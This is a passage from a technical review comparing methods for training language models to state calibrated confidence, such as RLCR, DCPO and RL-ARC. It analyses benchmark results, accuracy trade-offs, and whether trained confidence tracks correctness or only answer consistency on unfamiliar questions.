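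Some of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may come from the prompt. Asking the RLVR model to state its confidence lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points, and asking the untrained model to do so lowered its accuracy by 2.6. RLCR is 3.9 points less accurate than the RLVR model when that model is not asked for its confidence, but only 0.9 points less accurate when it is. DCPO used the same instruction and lost no accuracy, so a model can learn to state its confidence without becoming less accurate. The comparison lacks a control model trained with the instruction but rewarded only for correctness.

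Removing the separation from DCPO lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled its ECE to 0.258. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the mask. But RLCR also uses one reward for every token and its ECE is 0.139, so sharing a reward can't by itself explain the higher figure. For comparison with the 3.5-point loss, accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 61.1% when Ma and colleagues varied the weight on group accuracy in the confidence target, with the mask always in place. If the mask fully protected the answers, changing the target could not have affected them, so this 2.4-point range must come from either leakage through the shared weights or ordinary variation between runs.

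The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues took the finished RLVR model and trained it for 80 more steps on the Brier reward alone. They call this variant off-policy and conclude that calibration must be trained alongside the answers. But the variant changes the schedule, the scoring rule and the confidence target all at once. They also don't specify whether they applied the reward to the answer tokens. If they did, the drop from 60.4% to 56.3% could be the start of the collapse that a calibration-only reward causes.

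Their classifier also does not support the claim that RLVR distorts a model's internal representations too much for later calibration to work. Its inputs were the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, not the internal representations, and its target was the group's accuracy, which is the same for right and wrong answers to a question. An AUROC of 0.575 is unsurprising under those conditions.

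### RLCR's evidence for training together

Damani and colleagues gave separate methods a stronger test. Their main classifiers started from a full copy of Qwen2.5-7B and read the question, the reasoning and the answer. In the first experiment, they trained the answering model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, two thirds of which lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. In the second, they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested on three benchmarks, including MATH-500.

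| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | Maths accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| RLVR plus classifier (log score) | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| RLVR plus linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 72.9% | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| RLVR, then Brier reward on analysis and confidence only | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | – | – | – | – |
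| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| RLCR after fine-tuning | – | – | – | – | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Of the methods in the table, RLCR has the best confidence on HotpotQA by every measure. The average probability that the RLVR model gave to its answer tokens ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. The probe and the masked variant have respectable ECEs, but neither beats the Brier score of about 0.23 that a model with 62% or 63% accuracy would get by always stating that accuracy. Their confidence mostly reflects the model's overall accuracy and does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

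The classifier does better than RLCR on mathematics. It has the same ECE but ranks answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, and it does not change the answers. RLCR caught up only after fine-tuning on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had written the analysis of uncertainty. The classifier's disadvantage is that it requires a second large network.

Part of RLCR's advantage comes from the analysis of uncertainty that the model writes before giving its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip this analysis, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and the average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the same analysis to the RLVR model reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Ma and colleagues prompted for a confidence straight after the answer, so their RLCR model probably didn't write this analysis.

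The masked variant resembles DCPO but doesn't test it, because it started from a finished RLVR model and trained only the confidence, while DCPO starts from the original model and trains answers and confidence together. Damani and colleagues suggest that an RLVR model may be a poor starting point because its outputs vary less. Their histograms support this, with nearly all of the RLVR model's confidence values between 0.9 and 1. As with ConfTuner, a model that nearly always writes the same number learns slowly from its mistakes. Wang and colleagues prove that in reinforcement learning, if a model writes one number with probability 1 − ε, the expected gradient on the scores of all the possible numbers adds up to at most 2ε.

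Both camps found worse calibration when they added a calibration reward after RLVR than when they trained calibration alongside the answers. They disagree about whether calibration and answers should share a reward.

### Three methods in one set-up

Wang and colleagues trained RLCR, DCPO and a two-stage method under the same conditions. The two-stage method applies Rewarding Doubt, the clipped log-score training of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, to a finished RLVR model. All runs used Qwen3-8B, groups of eight responses and up to 8,192 tokens per response. They ran each method twice, once from the usual starting point and once after CalibSFT, which fine-tunes the model on mixed confidence targets to teach it to use the whole confidence scale. The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks.

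| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | Accuracy after CalibSFT | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.73 | 0.311 | 0.315 | – | – | – | – |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.144 | 0.145 | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.128 | 0.086 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.78 | 0.147 | 0.122 | 64.8% | 0.85 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Two stages | 65.6% | 0.81 | 0.155 | 0.169 | 67.6% | 0.87 | 0.129 | 0.143 |

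RLCR did not lose accuracy here. It scored 59.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.9% for DCPO and 52.9% for plain RLVR, whereas Ma and colleagues had found it almost 9 points behind DCPO on the same test. These figures are less noisy than theirs because each model answered every problem 32 times. DCPO still had slightly better ECE, but RLCR ranked answers better.

Starting from CalibSFT mattered more than the choice of method. After CalibSFT, the three methods had Brier scores within 0.001 of each other, and each ranked answers better than any method did without it. The two-stage method, which a narrow starting distribution should hurt most, had the highest accuracy and AUROC. It still had the highest ECE, but recalibrating on held-out answers can reduce that error without changing the ranking.

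Separate rewards also didn't stop confidence scores from getting worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones during training. In RLCR, DCPO and CoCA, in which the model states its confidence before answering, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Eight responses to the same question contained on average fewer than 5.3 different confidence values. CalibSFT roughly doubled that number.

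On eight benchmarks of general reasoning and factual knowledge that were not in any method's training data, the order changed again. The two-stage method had the lowest ECE (0.240), followed by RLCR (0.312) and DCPO (0.324). After CalibSFT, all three ECEs were between 0.173 and 0.189, with DCPO's the lowest.

### A second confidence, for the reasoning

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026) keeps the single reward and tries to remove its drawback in another way. The model states two numbers, its confidence c in the answer and its confidence r in the reasoning. The reward is RLCR's minus a penalty of 0.4(c − r)² if the answer is right and 0.15r² if it is wrong. The penalty is meant to make the model confident in an answer only when it is also confident in the reasoning behind it. No one grades the reasoning, so only the correctness of the answer determines what r measures.

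The extra penalty makes the reward slightly improper, which Lee and Lee do not discuss. If an answer has a 0.70 chance of being right, setting both derivatives of the expected reward to zero gives a best c of 0.67 and a best r of 0.58. The best c is never more than 0.03 below the true probability. Since most of these models are overconfident, lowering c slightly may reduce their ECE without making them better at judging answers.

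| Training, mathematics benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Qwen3-8B accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 56.9% | 0.45 | 0.40 | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| RLVR plus separate estimator | 56.9% | 0.72 | 0.21 | 66.6% | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.58 | 0.22 | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 |

To check the calibration gain, Lee and Lee shuffled RL-ARC's confidence values at random among the answers, which removes any link between a value and its answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, ECE rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, still well below RLCR's 0.22, so most of the improvement over RLCR on these benchmarks came from the overall distribution of the confidence values. On benchmarks unlike the training data, shuffling raised ECE from 0.16 to 0.19, close to RLCR's 0.20, so the gain there depended on which answer got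 which value.

The accuracy gain over RLCR is fragile. With Qwen2.5-7B it is 1.7 points, averaged over five equally weighted benchmarks, and 1.3 of those points come from AIME 2024, where RL-ARC solved four of the 30 problems and RLCR solved two. Changing the sizes of the two penalties moved average accuracy between 54.1% and 57.6%, with no clear pattern. The reward itself also gives no clear reason to expect a gain. Compared with RLCR, RL-ARC gives slightly less reward for improving an answer whose chance of being right is below about 0.7, and slightly more above that.

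The separate estimator again does well on mathematics. It ranks Qwen2.5-7B's answers far better than either jointly trained model does, and it matches RL-ARC on Qwen3-8B.

### Why the accuracy results disagree

The next table shows the accuracy of RLVR, RLCR and DCPO on tests that resemble the training data. Some of the averages for Ma and colleagues' additional models and code benchmarks were calculated for this report from their individual results.

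| Study | Model and task | RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | – |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | – |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | – |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
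| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | – |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | – |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | – |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | – |
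| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |

RLCR was less accurate than RLVR in twelve of the thirteen comparisons, with a median drop of 1.6 points. RLCR therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly, although Damani and colleagues' own tests were too small to establish this. On their 1,000 HotpotQA questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. DCPO matched or slightly exceeded RLVR in all five comparisons.

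Neither the choice of model nor the task explains why accuracy sometimes falls by 4 points and sometimes not at all. Qwen3-8B appears in all four studies, and its result on mathematics ranges from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.2. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on problems from the same collection in two studies, but lost 0.2 points on mathematics in one and 2.0 in the other. Small tests account for some of the variation. The largest drop was 7.4 points, for Lee and Lee's Llama model, and 5.0 of those points come from ten problems on a 40-problem competition.

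Differences in how the studies handled GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards fit the pattern better. In a group with only wrong answers, the division magnifies small differences in confidence, and when every token shares one reward, these differences also train the reasoning. Suppose seven of eight wrong answers have confidence 0.90 and one has 0.80. Under RLCR, the less confident response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone right answer would get among seven wrong ones if all eight had confidence 0.90. Training then reinforces its wrong reasoning as strongly as it would reinforce right reasoning. Without the division, the two advantages would be 0.15 and 1.58. Groups with only wrong answers are most common on hard questions, and Ma and colleagues' Qwen3-8B lost accuracy on the competition questions.

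Damani and colleagues left out the division, and RLCR lowered their accuracy by no more than 0.9 points. Tan and colleagues also left it out and lost at most about 2 points with the same reward. Wang and colleagues kept the division but discarded every group in which all the answers were right or all were wrong, and RLCR raised accuracy. Ma and colleagues describe GRPO with the division, and Lee and Lee say they used GRPO and mention no change to it. All the losses above 1 point in the table come from these last two studies. DCPO would avoid the problem even with the division, because its mask prevents differences in confidence from affecting the reasoning tokens.

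The studies differ in many other ways, including response length and the exact prompt, so this explanation is still a conjecture. A developer could easily test it by training RLCR on the same questions with and without the division, and with and without the groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. If accuracy fell only when both the division and those groups were present, the drop would come from the training algorithm, and a combined reward would not need a mask to avoid it.

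## What the trained confidence tracks on unfamiliar questions

The comparisons of joint and separate training mostly used test questions similar to the training questions. Users also ask about other subjects, and the optimality results do not cover those. Training minimises

Σ w(x) · L(c(x), p(x))

where w(x) is the share of the training data that consists of question x. A question with w(x) = 0 adds nothing to this sum, whatever confidence the model states for it. A strictly proper rule penalises a wrong probability only on questions that someone scores.

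Two predictors can have the same training loss and still disagree on unfamiliar questions. In an invented example, a model answers half of its training questions consistently, giving one answer to each question in 95 of 100 samples, and that answer is always right. On the other half, it spreads its answers evenly over four options, one of which is correct. One predictor predicts the model's expected accuracy, and the other predicts the share of samples that give the most common answer. Both predict 0.95 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, so any scoring rule gives them the same score on the training questions.

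On a new question where 95 of 100 samples give the same wrong answer, the second predictor states 0.95. Expected accuracy is at most 0.05, because only the other five samples could be right. If all five are right, stating 0.95 has an expected Brier score of 0.86, compared with 0.05 for stating the true accuracy.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax and colleagues tested which of these two quantities a trained confidence follows. They used ten small open-weight models and three sources of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, the medical dataset MedMCQA, and generated arithmetic problems. The models answered without writing any reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of every option directly, including the correct one, which gives the expected accuracy p(x). Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities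 are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the Shannon entropy of the model's answer probabilities and M is the number of options. The formula gives the same value whether a firm answer is right or wrong, as this calculation for four options shows.

| Answer probabilities | Expected accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on the right option, 5% on one wrong option | 0.95 | 0.86 |
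| 95% on one wrong option, 5% on the right option | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

A linear probe produced the confidence c(x) before the model answered, and the training loss was the root-mean-square difference between c(x) and p(x). The target p(x) is the exact probability of a correct answer rather than a noisy 0 or 1. The added weights affected only the confidence output, so the answering policy stayed fixed. Errors in the confidence on new questions therefore cannot be due to an improper score or a moving target.

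The researchers held out whole topics for testing, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. Before training, the models' verbalized confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the probe's correlation was 0.73. (Part of this gain may come from replacing a written number with a probe.)

A correlation of 0.73 doesn't show what the probe had learned. On the medical test questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, even on the many questions where it chose the same wrong option almost every time. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

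The next table gives the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over models. A negative value means that confidence correlates more with consistency than with accuracy. The last column is from a rerun of the whole experiment with the probe halfway through the network.

| Training questions | Test questions | Probe at the end | Probe in the middle |
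|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro or medical | Held-out topics of the same dataset | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Arithmetic | Held-out type of arithmetic | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and medical | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| MMLU-Pro or medical | All datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

The arithmetic exception is weaker than it looks because the held-out questions, multiplication by a one-digit number, resembled the training questions, which included addition of one-digit numbers and multiplication by larger ones. When the questions changed to medicine, a probe trained on arithmetic again tracked consistency. A probe in the middle of the network still tracked consistency but tracked accuracy much less well than a probe at the end. This rules out the simple explanation that the probe at the end merely reads the answer probabilities that the network is about to output.

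Yax and colleagues then measured how far each of 38,581 test questions lay from the 100 most similar training questions, using a separate model that represents texts as vectors. The greater the distance, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49). This measure is rougher than the others because it compares confidence with the raw consistency value. On a question with evenly spread answers, a predictor that used only consistency should still state a confidence of 0.25, which this measure would count as tracking accuracy.

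Consistency tracking peaked early in training and then stayed stable. On MMLU-Pro and the medical questions, confidence began to track accuracy later, and only on the training questions, where the tracking became almost perfect. On the held-out topics, confidence kept tracking consistency. The model was largely memorising which training questions it gets wrong, so a developer who watched only the training loss would have mistaken memorisation for steady progress.

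### Why consistency can be the best available guess

A predictor that bases its confidence on the consistency of a model's answers can still be calibrated on the training questions. Suppose the model gives the same answer in 95 of 100 samples on each of a set of training questions. That answer is right on 80% of the questions, and the other five samples are right on the rest. If the predictor can't tell which questions the model usually gets right, it should state 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77 for all of them, which is calibrated. In a new subject where the model is just as consistent but its usual answer is right on only 40% of questions, the correct number is 0.41, but the predictor still states 0.77.

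Yax and colleagues suggest that a model's false beliefs may be as firm as its true ones, with nothing inside the model to distinguish them. The consistency of a model's answers is available as a signal on any question, so confidence based on it transfers to unfamiliar ones. The model's record on a topic can only be learned from graded answers on that topic, and an outside observer could learn it equally well.

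Evidence from other studies fits this account, though not perfectly. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) compared two predictors trained on TriviaQA questions. One used the answering model's activations after it had read the question. The other was a classifier that used only an unrelated model's representation of the question's text. The table averages their AUROC values over six answering models.

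| Test questions | Question text only | Model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The outside observer did slightly better on familiar questions and worse on most others, as would be expected if it had learned how often the model was right on each topic. The activations contained some signal that transferred to unfamiliar questions, but AUROC can't be used to tell whether that signal tracked error or only hesitation. The questions that prompted "I don't know" had especially low scores, which is consistent with both explanations.

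Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own accuracy. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly and always predicting success would do as well. But the researchers saw a similar pattern with other models and when the predictor could read the answer.

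A model's success may be harder to predict in advance when it reasons at length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict success on mathematics problems before the model wrote anything. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rank correlation between the probes' predictions and the actual success rate fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort. At high effort, the outcome depends more on text the model has not yet written. Higher accuracy may also explain part of the fall, because success rates vary less when the model solves nearly every problem.

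### RLCR outside its training data

A model trained with RLCR outputs its confidence after reasoning and answering, so it has more information than a probe that sees only the question. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained models on six other datasets. RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for RLVR and 0.24 for the separate classifier trained on the log score. RLCR was much better calibrated on HotpotQA itself, where its ECE was 0.03.

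| Dataset | RLVR accuracy | ECE, RLVR | ECE, log classifier | ECE, Brier classifier | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, log classifier | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
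| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

RLVR's stated confidence is almost 100% on every question, as it was on HotpotQA, so its ECE equals its error rate in every row. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, its accuracy is 91%, so its ECE is only about 0.09 and it appears to be the best calibrated of the four, even though its AUROC is only 0.50. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy is 12% and its ECE is about 0.88. RLCR ranked its CommonsenseQA answers far better than RLVR did, but its stated confidence was much too low.

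The Brier-trained classifier's low ECE on SimpleQA (0.06) is also accidental, but for the opposite reason. Its ECE of 0.63 on GSM8K is possible only if it gave low confidence to answers that were mostly right.

RLCR's lead over the log-trained classifier in average ECE also depends on SimpleQA. Without that dataset, RLCR averages 0.18 and the classifier 0.16. RLCR's advantage in ranking is more consistent, with a higher AUROC on all six datasets.

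Much of RLCR's remaining error arises because its confidence changes too little between subjects. If nearly all groups of answers within each dataset erred in the same direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12%, and 61% on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 91%. Wang and colleagues also report that average confidence changes far less than accuracy from task to task.

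### Measurements that separate the two kinds of knowledge

Neither ECE nor overall AUROC shows whether a model can detect its own errors. For most errors, the model's answers vary when the question is sampled repeatedly, so a predictor that detects only this variation can score well on both metrics. A more informative test uses only the errors that the model repeats consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled fifteen extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all fifteen matched the original wrong answer. They then compared how well several methods distinguished right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors.

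| Method | AUROC, other errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples (semantic entropy) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on its training dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, tested on another dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Agreement among samples was no better than chance at detecting self-consistent errors, which are by definition errors the model repeats across samples. The probes did worse on these errors than on others but stayed well above chance, even on a new dataset, so the activations must hold some information about correctness beyond consistency. These probes had two advantages over those of Yax and colleagues. They had access to the answer, and the ones tested on self-consistent errors had been trained only on right answers and self-consistent errors, so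 signs of hesitation were of little use.

Adding a second model helps because the two models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones but fewer errors of other kinds, so self-consistent errors were a larger share of their errors.

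The comparison is stricter if it includes only unanimous answers, both right and wrong. A predictor that uses only agreement then gives every answer the same score and has an AUROC of 0.5, so a higher AUROC reflects knowledge of errors that agreement doesn't capture. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) provides weak evidence that models have some of this knowledge without confidence training. On 100 TriviaQA questions, verbalized confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 for two models, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three more samples. But the two models together made only seventeen errors, six of them unanimous.

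Researchers can also subtract the consistency signal statistically. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, removed the part of verbalized confidence that the model's answer probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer, but predicted correctness barely better than chance. These models had no special confidence training. Removing the part that consistency predicts from a trained model's confidence in the same way would show how much knowledge of errors the training had added.

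Both measurements need subjects that are absent from the training data, since a model can memorise how often it is right on familiar ones. A second model trained on the same graded answers is a useful control, because anything it predicts equally well can be predicted without access to the first model's internal state. Running the unanimous-answer test on RLCR's answers to the six unfamiliar datasets would show whether its better ranking comes from detecting mistakes or from detecting uncertainty.
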